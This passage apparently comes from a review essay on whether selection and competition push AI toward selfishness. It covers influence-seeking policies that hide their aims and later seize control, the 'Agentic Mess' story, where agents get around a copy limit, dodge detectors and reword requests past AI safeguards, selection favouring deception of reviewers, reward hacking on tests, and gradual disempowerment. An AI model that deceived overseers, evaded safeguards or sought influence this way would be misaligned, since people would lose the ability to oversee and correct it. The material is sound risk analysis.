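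Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. They might be common, because many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training gradually modifies policies that already succeed, so a policy might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. Still, he finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

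Once influence-seeking behavior had appeared, it would be hard to remove. If developers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed nice and straightforward, seeming so would become the best way to gain influence. People or programs could suppress the behavior only while they could out-think the systems showing it. Those systems might do useful work for years, until a war or a serious cyberattack set off failures in many automated systems at once. The influence-seeking systems could then gain more by taking control than by cooperating.

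Christiano's "patterns" include organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. A pattern could be a policy in one computer or be spread across a whole economy. But he describes patterns as wanting influence, and the catastrophe depends on them changing their behaviour when their incentives change, which a tube of RNA could not do. In this account, selection makes the patterns common, but much of the damage comes from their goals.

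Later work distinguishes habits from goals more precisely. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely do unintended things to score well, such as writing the answers to particular tests into a program. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes such rote tricks from a motive to be selected. A "deployment influence seeker", for example, aims to be the system people use and may give up reward to achieve this. Training could spread either, but if developers fixed the tests, a system with only the trick would fail, while one with the motive would have a reason to find another trick.

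### Substrate needs and the "Agentic Mess"

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen apply selection to hardware as well as software. Their argument, called substrate-needs convergence, is about AI that could maintain and replace all its own parts without human workers. The parts would vary, because the system would keep learning new code and because no manufacturing process is perfect. Variants with side effects that helped them last, or caused more of them to be made, would accumulate. Over time, the system would change its surroundings to suit machines. Chip factories need very clean air, harsh chemicals and a lot of electricity, whereas people need food, water and mild temperatures. Landry and Ellen expect that the surroundings would eventually meet the machines' needs at the expense of people's, whatever goals the system started with.

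One objection is that computers can copy data almost perfectly. Error-correcting codes can make copying errors as rare as engineers want, which seems to leave selection no variation to act on. But these codes check only that a file is unchanged, not how newly learned code will behave or interact with everything else. A better objection is that a supervising AI could act as an immune system and stop runaway variants early. Defenders of the argument reply that selection would also act on the supervisor, and that no system can predict all the effects of its own future parts.

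The argument depends mostly on this last claim, which is much stronger than the observation that prediction is difficult. A supervisor does not need to foresee everything if it can notice harmful changes and reverse them in time. The argument also includes no rate, so it is compatible with the danger arriving in decades or in a million years.

"Agentic Mess", a 2023 story from the AI Safety Camp research programme, describes a much faster process that needs only ordinary servers. Volunteer programmers build an agent that improves itself to raise its average score on a set of benchmarks. They include a routine to stop it from running more than one copy of itself. The agent treats the resulting error as a bug and works around it, because copies can share the work. The copies differ slightly, and some learn to run on outside servers.

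From then on, selection increasingly shapes the copies. Defenders write detectors, and the copies that the detectors miss survive. AI companies block requests for help with self-improvement, but some copies get through by rewording or translating their requests. The survivors fight over computing power, and supply chains fail. One agent, probably still aiming for a high benchmark score, gains control by helping people restore order.

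The story is meant as an illustration, not a prediction, and it is not evidence that any of this would happen. It shows how the two kinds of account could combine. Copying begins as a means to a goal, as Omohundro described, and selection then favours elusive copies that none of the programmers asked for.

### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks by asking for a formal model in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He noted that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models. Hendrycks argued almost entirely in words, yet according to Cowen put the probability of doom above 80%.

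Cowen wanted any model to include two simple facts. First, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. Users already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and few employers want ruthless assistants. Second, people can set terms for AI systems as they do for employees, by tying rewards to results, which economists call a principal-agent contract. The right contract might get ideal work from an AI system that is indifferent to risk. A system that is averse to risk will do less than it should, but often still a fair amount. If a system does nothing useful, people can stop investing in it, and it will not spread.

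Hendrycks comes closest to an answer in an appendix on artificial selection, in which people select for traits they want. Hendrycks argues there that competition limits what people can choose. A company may prefer a safer system but buy the more effective one to keep up with its rivals. Even if most developers remove selfish traits, others can sell systems that have them. After a system is released, it may be too late to choose again because people have come to depend on it. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and counts nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection.

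This answers Cowen only in part. Competition does limit choice, but which systems succeed depends on what buyers want. If buyers will pay for honesty and obedience, competition will spread honest and obedient systems, whether or not the process is called natural selection. A model could help answer Cowen's question about how much ruthlessness people would choose, but the appendix does not contain one.

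Researchers have since built models that include human choice. In Lo and Zhao's model, people's responses affect how AI systems reproduce, and AI behaviour affects how the human population grows. The model also allows for failures that hit a whole lineage at once, because its members share weights and infrastructure. Lo and Zhao find that helpful behaviour can win while AI systems still need people to restore them, which supports Cowen's "at least for a while".

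People have even more control in Harris's model. Each AI program designs possible successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Harris regards talk of the programs' intentions as unhelpful, since a program's successors follow mechanically from its code. Fitness may not rise, because a program could design a worse successor, which could design a worse one still. But it does rise to the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of leaving a locked copy of itself.

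Under those conditions, people's ability to choose does not protect them from deception. Suppose reviewers give out computing power according to how good a program seems, and deception makes it seem better. An honest program with a capability of 10 scores 10. One with a capability of 9 that gains 2 points by deceiving reviewers scores 11 and gets more descendants. One with a capability of 10 and the same skill at deception scores 12 and beats both. Harris proves that, in general, selection will then favour capability and deception together. These programs evolve to please people, as Cowen expected, but they do so partly by misleading them.

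The result depends on reviewers who keep rewarding deception they cannot see. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead. The model leaves out Cowen's contracts and does not let the programs adapt to what people do. It shows that selection by people can favour a harmful trait, but not that it usually will. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, argues that people with foresight could just as well select for docility.

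## The view that AI development is domestication, not natural selection

Dogs meet Lewontin's three conditions. They vary in temperament, their puppies partly inherit it, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Most breeds are still meek and obedient, because breeders have kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI systems today are more like dogs than wild animals, and that Hendrycks's premises therefore give no good reason to expect selfish AI.

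On this view, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His premises need only Lewontin's broad sense, which covers a breeder choosing puppies, but the evidence that selection makes creatures selfish comes from the wild, where nobody does the choosing. AI does undergo natural selection in the broad sense, but the result depends on what the selectors want. The products of AI companies do not undergo selection in the narrow sense, where nobody chooses, which does tend to produce selfishness.

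Boudry and Friederich also use "selfish" more narrowly than Hendrycks, for an AI system that has its own continued existence as a goal regardless of what its designers want. In Hendrycks's wider sense, we could say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich object only that this description is unnecessary, since people's taste for floppy ears already explains the breed. Part of the dispute is therefore verbal. A system that spread by misleading its buyers, with no goal of surviving, would be selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in theirs, and it would do the same damage under either definition.

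### Degrees of Darwinism

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", with a dimension for each of several features. At one extreme are paradigm cases of natural selection, and towards the other are populations that meet Lewontin's conditions only marginally. Boudry and Friederich take four dimensions from the book:

- Fidelity: copies must be accurate enough to preserve successful traits, but not so accurate that nothing changes. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because their copies don't vary.
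- Reproductive specialisation: in most animals, only eggs and sperm carry traits to the next generation. Slime moulds have no such clear division.
- Smoothness: if small inherited changes have small effects on fitness, a population can improve gradually.
- Intrinsic causes: success may depend on an individual's own features or on accidents.

For AI, they also consider how features are passed on. A wild animal inherits almost everything from its parents, while a company can borrow a rival's idea, so lines of descent mix. They think the most important factor is whether anyone with foresight directs the process, by designing the variants or choosing among them. Choosing matters more, because a breeder who waits for random mutations can still decide what the breed becomes.

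The table places four populations on these dimensions. The escaped AI is hypothetical and copies itself between machines without anyone's permission.

| Dimension | Wild animals | Dogs | Corporate software | Escaped AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | High, with some mutations | High, with some mutations | Near perfect | Near perfect, so copies may not vary unless something edits them |
| Reproductive specialisation | High | High | Low | Low |
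| Typical changes | Small | Small | Small fixes and complete redesigns | Small edits, or redesigns if the AI can make them |
| What success depends on | Own traits and luck | Traits that breeders like | Usefulness, price and marketing | Finding computers and avoiding deletion |
| Lines of descent | Mostly from parents | From parents | From older products and rivals | Mostly from the parent copy |
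| Who chooses | Nobody | Breeders | Companies, customers and regulators | Nobody, or the AI itself |

Escape alone would not make an AI population fully Darwinian, since the copies might all be identical. If the AI could plan, it might direct its own evolution as an engineer would, in which case selection would not be blind. Boudry and Friederich consider this a danger too, but a different one from the danger Hendrycks describes.

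A population's position in the space is also a poor guide to how fast a harmful trait could spread. Software differs from wildlife because developers borrow ideas and deliberately redesign their systems, but these practices could also spread a bad feature through an industry faster than inheritance would.

### Control over reproduction

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems easily meet this standard. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild.

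The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, is harder to classify as domestication. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are moving closer to an ecosystem, where humans no longer control selection. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still decide which agents have descendants because they chose the tests.

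Domestication does not guarantee safety. Breeders have produced vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could select AI weapons for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Breeding also does not always remove old instincts. Boudry's essay version of *The Selfish Machine* notes that farm animals still fight for their lives after thousands of years of domestication.

Hendrycks argued that competition takes the choice away from people. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

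Proponents of the domestication view concede that AI differs from reactors and airlines. A reactor fails in specific, well-understood ways, while a general-purpose AI system could fail in many ways, and its makers don't fully understand how it works. Proponents reply that early breeders didn't understand heredity either, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, but still weren't selecting blindly. This is a fair answer to the charge of blindness. But the airline comparison has another weakness, because a plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, while harm from an AI system may be hard to see or may fall on people who never bought it.

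In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich conclude only that "no compelling case has so far been made" that market competition will produce selfish, dominance-seeking AI, not that AI is safe. They also accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's argument. They would expect many generations of competition for resources to produce animal-like agents that sought dominance and resisted attempts to switch them off, if AI systems reproduced without human control, their copies varied, and nobody with foresight chose which survived.

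This could happen if a rogue actor set up such a contest, if someone released AI systems by mistake, or in some way nobody has thought of. Working on the paper brought Friederich's and Boudry's views closer together. Friederich now worries less about evolution making AI selfish but still worries about other disasters, while Boudry takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

### What machine learning selects

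The engineer Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, compares what selection acts on in nature and in machine learning. In nature, it acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before breeding passes nothing on, so self-preservation is a precondition for everything else that evolves. In machine learning, selection acts on parameters (the weights), architectures (the designs that arrange them), training procedures and data. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on a set of tasks, and researchers keep the designs and methods that work. None of this rewards a system for staying in existence.

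In many AI products, it is unclear what would have to survive for natural selection to apply. A product may combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop. During training, even weights that perform badly are useful because their errors are used to calculate the next adjustment, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing to the next generation.

Drexler accepts that AI systems could have goals. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns in the right context. Reinforcement learning or a design that keeps a goal in place could also produce goal-directed behaviour. Drexler calls such agency "contingent" because it depends on conditions that developers and regulators can change. He worries more about AI that succeeds too well at pleasing people, much as social media algorithms hold their users'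 attention but cause addiction and polarisation.

If AI development is domestication, there is one less reason to expect a survival instinct, but whole systems are still selected. Companies choose which finished models to release, retire and build on. Training can also favour any policy that scores well, whatever its aim, which was Christiano's concern about influence-seeking. A system can therefore learn behaviour that keeps it in use even if its ancestors never struggled to survive.

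*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 paper by Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reaches a similar view from biology. Living things constantly rebuild themselves and die if they stop. Natural selection has given them many internal checks that stand in for selection, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. A language model has no self-rebuilding process to protect. If its power fails, it stops and does nothing to get the power back. Its goals come from its users, and people select it for usefulness. Heylighen therefore expects it to be submissive rather than domineering, though he warns that a chatbot that flatters its users can also encourage their delusions.

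Heylighen also doubts that a language model would adopt a monstrous plan in pursuit of a simple goal. No agent could examine every route to its goal. Even in chess, 60 turns with about 30 possible moves each allow 30^60 sequences, or roughly 4 × 10^88. Language models avoid this search by continuing a text in ways people would find plausible, and almost no human text would suggest making paperclips out of people.

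That is a reasonable argument against one kind of disaster, but harmful shortcuts can be much more ordinary. For example, writing test answers into a program is a plausible next step, but not one the user wanted.

Heylighen makes an exception for agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently. If they needed electricity to copy themselves, for example, they might start competing with people for it. He therefore considers present language models essentially helpful and autonomously replicating agents dangerous, which is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

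### Whether deception serves any interest

The distinction is harder to apply to AI systems that already mislead people. Müller and colleagues objected that deceptive behaviour makes it hard for the people selecting systems to tell which are safe. Boudry answered in a commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, and Müller and colleagues replied in the same journal. Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?*, an essay posted that month.

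Boudry starts from the biological meaning of deception, in which false information benefits the deceiver. A moth with misleading wing markings does not know it is deceiving anything, but moths with better markings leave more offspring, so the deception helps the genes for those markings spread. Boudry sees no such feedback in a deployed language model, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. It continues a story about a scheming AI much as it would continue a love story, without wanting anything. AI companies also train against deceptive behaviour when they notice it, so deception tends to reduce a model's fitness.

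Müller and colleagues answer that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may soon use it to "create leverage over humans". Boudry agrees with them that complex systems have to be judged by their behaviour, but notes that until recently dog breeders had to judge dogs the same way.

Boudry's test for an interest is useful, but looking only at deployed models leaves out the stages where selection happens. If human reviewers score misleading answers higher, training strengthens the tendency to mislead. If the resulting model also sells better, its makers are more likely to base the next one on it. The tendency then has an interest, in Boudry's thin sense, even though no particular chatbot does. Deception spread in a similar way in Harris's model.

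Müller and colleagues have not shown that deceptive AI systems have outcompeted honest ones over many generations, which is the evidence Boudry asks for. The source of the deception matters for safety, because deception that merely imitates human writing should change with the context, while deception favoured by selection should persist and become harder to detect.

The two sides agree more than the exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. In the earlier essay, he finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, through an accident or a malicious release, though he expects a long arms race rather than the end of the world.

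### Removing the variant

We can test the domestication view on the coding-assistant variant whose file format earned it 5% more copies each round. Suppose people now delete 10% of the variant's copies each round. Relative to the ordinary version, its numbers change by a factor of

1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945.

It shrinks by about 5.5% a round, so its share falls from 1% to about 0.25% after 25 rounds. Deleting any fraction above about 4.8% would also make it shrink.

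Below that threshold, deletion only delays the takeover:

| What people do each round | Growth factor | Result, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.05 | Half the population after 94 rounds |
| Delete 10% of the variant's copies | 0.945 | 0.25% after 25 rounds |
| Try to delete 10%, but recognise only four in ten of those copies | 1.008 | Half the population after 577 rounds |
| Make 10% more copies because the variant is profitable | 1.155 | Half the population after 32 rounds |

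Poor detection can also give false reassurance. Suppose one in a thousand variant copies uses a form of the format that inspectors do not recognise. The copies they recognise almost disappear, so the inspectors report success. Meanwhile, the hidden strain grows by 5% a round and makes up half the population after about 236 rounds. A human breeder can make this mistake in practice, since one has failed to catch digital organisms.

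A supplier that profits from the variant may knowingly promote it. Müller and colleagues similarly argue that even if developers select for docility, other companies may select released AI systems for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and attackers may select them for offensive power.

Boudry replies that this is still breeding, done by people who have bad intentions or want to profit, and compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. He adds that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on a single selfish type, just as dog owners have produced many kinds of dog.

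Boudry is right that the harm then begins with human motives, and this gives regulators someone to hold responsible. But domestication protects people only if those doing the selecting want what is good for people. In Harris's model, a program's success in getting copied can be related to its usefulness without guaranteeing it. If there is no limit to the harm a program can do, the outcome can be catastrophic even when fitness reaches its maximum and people choose what to copy at every step.

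## The view that the danger lies in competition between institutions

A company that chooses its AI systems carefully can still lose customers to one that chooses only for speed. Some researchers therefore think the danger lies in competition between firms, states and ways of working. On this view, catastrophe does not require any AI system to copy itself or seek power. People hand work to AI because their rivals have, and the institutions that do best are increasingly those that operate without people.

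The idea is older than today's AI. In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits made future beings fit. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. His answer was that no particular person is to blame, and he called the cause "Moloch", after a god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children.

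### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, turned this into a story about AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that there are several powerful parties. The story, which Critch calls the production web, goes like this:

1. Competing software companies sell AI management assistants that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants can do almost all of their work.
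2. Companies that make little use of the assistants fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.
3. The most automated companies close deals fastest and trade more and more with each other. Eventually a group of them, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, needs nothing from outside the group.
4. Within a few years, software and robots replace almost all of the group's workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
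5. Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the payment records they would have used to see what the companies were doing.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. It is hard to prove harm in court, because competition law looks at the welfare of consumers, who are getting cheap goods.
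7. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies' facilities and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand regular reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

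Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out each step, and robust because it continues when one participant stops. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and someone who wanders off will hurry to catch up. In the production web, if one company refuses to automate, another takes its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explains the process more by the structure of the market, such as whether there are monopolies or unions, than by the choices of particular firms.

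A process like this is goal-directed in roughly the way a thermostat is, but no part of it needs to represent the outcome. Critch advises against treating it as an agent.

The restaurant example also suggests intervening on the whole group, since it may be easier to persuade everyone to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group. Critch similarly expects that correcting or shutting down a single AI system or company would not be enough. He thinks it is also necessary to reduce the competitive pressure.

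The different versions make the idea clearer, but they are not independent evidence for it, because they all assume that automation brings a large competitive advantage and that governments fail to respond in time.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why institutions serve people at all. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A larger part, they argue, is that institutions have always needed human labour and thought. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

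People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP and payments for labour at about 60%. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make things for them. In a milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while a growing share of the economy serves AI. In a harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

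Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can produce ideas and pass them on, an ideology hostile to people could outlast its human followers.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to today's "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. This comparison is the closest they have to a historical test, but it is imperfect, since oil states still need human soldiers, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

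Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to keep the others in check can just move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will have enough to live on, but they will depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. As in Hendrycks's account of corporate competition, institutions that hold back risk losing to competitors that don't. All of this can happen without any AI system planning it.

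### Whether honest AI advisers would prevent it

Christiano, whose own 2019 essay had described influence-seeking patterns, objected to Critch's story soon after it appeared. He argued that if each company's AI really served its shareholders, it would compete hard, but the profits would still belong to the shareholders, who could spend them on food and clean water. If the AI chief executive saw a disaster coming, it would tell the board, and the companies' boards could look for an agreement with each other. On this reading, if people are dying while the factories run well, the AIs cannot be doing what their owners want, and the root problem is still misaligned AI.

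Other critics added that only a few governments would need to agree. These critics argued that those governments already regulate companies and have avoided nuclear war, and that honest AI advisers would tell the governments' leaders that the leaders were going to die too.

Christiano also doubted that looking after people would be much of a handicap. Suppose that investors on average put 99% of their income back into growth, while one investor saves 95% and spends the rest on living well. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, then by the time the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, the investor's share of it will have been multiplied by

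10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

That is a loss of about a third. Christiano's rough estimate was a half, but either way the investor is still very rich.

Critch replied that the main drawback of staying in control is the time it takes. At first, a company's board meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer all the boards to slow down, but none can risk doing so alone. The AI has followed instructions throughout, but the bargaining between the boards has failed.

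A handicap of this kind could be much larger than Christiano's. If the meetings halved a company's growth rate, it would grow only 100-fold while its rivals grew 10,000-fold, and its size relative to theirs would fall to a hundredth of what it was. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much oversight slows a company down, which neither had measured.

Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned". If each of a million steps preserved 99.99% of what people value, almost nothing would be left, because 0.9999^1,000,000 is less than 10^−43. But the calculation assumes that the losses multiply and that nobody corrects them along the way, and Christiano disputes this.

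Christiano answered that it is a textbook case of misalignment when an AI keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. To some extent, then, he and Critch are using the word "misalignment" differently, but they also disagree about what to work on. Christiano would try to build AI that stays faithful without constant checking, while Critch thinks an extra researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries can reach agreements.

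In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. By 2024, according to Kulveit and colleagues, he saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

### Responses to the disempowerment argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, applies Christiano's objection to Kulveit and colleagues' paper. It argues that even if wages disappear, income will still go to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. Most people own little capital, so a small elite might end up with nearly all the power, but it is hard to see how the elite would lose it too. According to the critique, a scenario in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme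 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help.

Kulveit replied that AI systems will often be aligned with institutions, and that the people nominally in charge of an institution may have little real power over it. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it is spent. Another reader pointed out that English kings lost their power through open conflict with Parliament, in which Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that people lose power without noticing.

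The critique also tries to make the best case for the other side, using a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies lose interest in selling truthful ones. People who want to compete must use AI systems that keep more than 99% of the resources for their own pointless projects, and new ideologies develop to excuse this. These AI systems are misaligned but do not seek power. The critique considers the scenario coherent but unlikely. The scenario does expose a weakness in Christiano's argument, because an honest adviser can warn only people who want honest advice.

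According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a more sympathetic response, people who cede more control to AI will outcompete those who cede less. But the AI systems it describes often have extreme goals, such as making as much money as possible. Its explanation therefore still involves goals, even if competition is the reason people give these systems so much control.

Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, from sociology. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies have movements, conflicts and sudden changes of direction. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but argue that automated surveillance and policing could defeat it. Jedlička is right that they give much less attention to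 how resistance might succeed.

### How this differs from self-copying software

In the institutional view, the unit copied is usually a way of working, such as letting an AI system approve loans. Companies adopt it by buying software, hiring consultants or imitating a rival. When software copies itself, the unit is instead a program, a set of weights or a piece of text.

Automated management can also spread without any company going out of business. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have automated their management. If ten of the others close and ten new automated companies replace them, the number rises to 30 through selection among companies. If ten of the others buy the software instead, the number also rises to 30, but every company survives. In the Price equation for companies, the first change belongs to the selection term and the second to the term for changes within a line of descent.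 We could call the second case selection too if we counted copies of the practice instead of companies. Much of the institutional argument is about companies adapting to incentives, as in the second case, so evidence against selection among companies would not refute it.

Software can copy itself in seconds, while institutions generally change over months or years. Critch's fastest version of the production web starts with software-run organisations that trade in a digital currency and takes a little over a year. Near the end, they build self-replicating factories, each of which produces five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week if none ran out of materials. These factories are replicators in the literal sense, though the scenario began with competition for business.

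Slower change gives people more time to respond but less warning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might notice a loss of control over military AI only after they have given up their authority, and calls for a formal framework to define such a loss.

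This view also calls for different evidence. For self-copying software, the evidence would be unauthorised copies, inherited differences between them and a reproduction number above 1. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much democratic processes still affect what governments do. Studies of individual users provide only indirect evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines chatbot conversations for signs such as a distorted picture of reality, but distinguishes these from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

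A rise in any of these measures would not be enough to show permanent disempowerment, because people often delegate decisions but keep the power to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. The second condition is hard to confirm in advance, but some evidence against it would be easy to recognise. If companies or governments regularly took important decisions back from AI systems without losing out to their rivals, competitive pressure would be weaker than this view requires.

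## How much harm computer worms did without goals

Computer worms are a cleaner test of what copying can do than competition between companies, which is hard to separate from everything else in an economy. Worms have spread across real networks since around 1980, and researchers measured some of the outbreaks closely. A simple worm runs the same instructions on every machine it reaches, without a plan or any representation of an outcome.

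Many worms also carry a payload, which is whatever the program does apart from spreading, such as deleting files. The author chose the harm that the payload does, but copying also does harm because the copies use up memory, processing time and network capacity.

### Early worms that copied too much

The first runaway worm was a research tool. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes worms at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which were programs that ran in several parts on idle computers and replaced any part that failed. One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, and when someone restarted one, the worm loaded itself again and the machine crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. The worm therefore never reached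 its full number of parts, so it kept adding machines until about 100 had crashed.

Worms could also grow when every part was working as designed. If a worm has two parts at opposite ends of a network and someone unplugs the link between them, each part stops receiving messages from the other and starts a replacement. The worm then has four parts when the link is restored.

Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a much more disruptive worm on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, he wanted to show how weak network security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice. It checked whether a machine already had a copy and usually did not copy itself if so. But Morris worried that programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely report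 that they had one, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven.

Morris badly underestimated how often his worm would reach machines it had already infected. A machine that the worm reached 70 times could collect ten extra copies. He had expected routine shutdowns every week or two to clear the copies away, but they built up much faster. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes machines so loaded with copies that they could do no other work, and some that failed completely.

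The usual figure for this outbreak, which Dawkins repeated, is 6,000 computers. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces this figure to an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had the worm. Someone then applied that percentage to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who asked users put the number at between 1,000 and 3,000, and the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower estimate of losses is too low, since two government laboratories alone reported losing $172,500. The worm destroyed no files, and most of the cost was staff time.

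The appeal court upheld Morris's conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to get into the computers without permission, but not that he meant to cause any loss. Knowing his intentions would not have helped much in predicting the damage, because it came from a wrong guess about how fast the worm would copy itself.

### The growth equation

Code Red, which spread among web servers in July 2001, gave researchers enough data to test a simple equation for a worm's growth. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, used

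da/dt = K·a·(1 − a),

where:

- a is the proportion of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, from 0 to 1.
- t is time, so da/dt is how fast that proportion is growing.
- K is the number of vulnerable machines that one copy reaches per unit of time at the start, when almost none have the worm.
- 1 − a is the proportion of vulnerable machines that do not have it yet.

At first 1 − a is close to 1, so growth is exponential and the number of copies doubles every (ln 2)/K. Later, more attempts reach machines that already have a copy, so the number of copies levels off. Epidemiologists use the same equation for a disease in a population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The equation is an approximation, since it uses the same K for every machine and assumes that nobody repairs any machines during the outbreak.

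K determines how fast a worm spreads, and the number of vulnerable machines limits how far it can spread. That number also affects K, because a worm that tries addresses at random succeeds more often when vulnerable machines are common.

Staniford and colleagues estimated a K of about 1.8 per hour for Code Red, so infections doubled roughly every 23 minutes. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, found that the worm infected more than 359,000 computers worldwide in under 14 hours. A nearly identical version had appeared a week earlier but hardly spread, because a programming error made every copy try the same addresses.

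Code Red's author meant it to do some harm. It defaced web pages on some machines, and its code included a timed attack on the White House website. But much of the disruption came from the volume of copying. *Code-Red Worms*, a summary by the internet measurement group CAIDA, reports that some routers and printers crashed when copies of the worm reached them, although the worm could not run on them.

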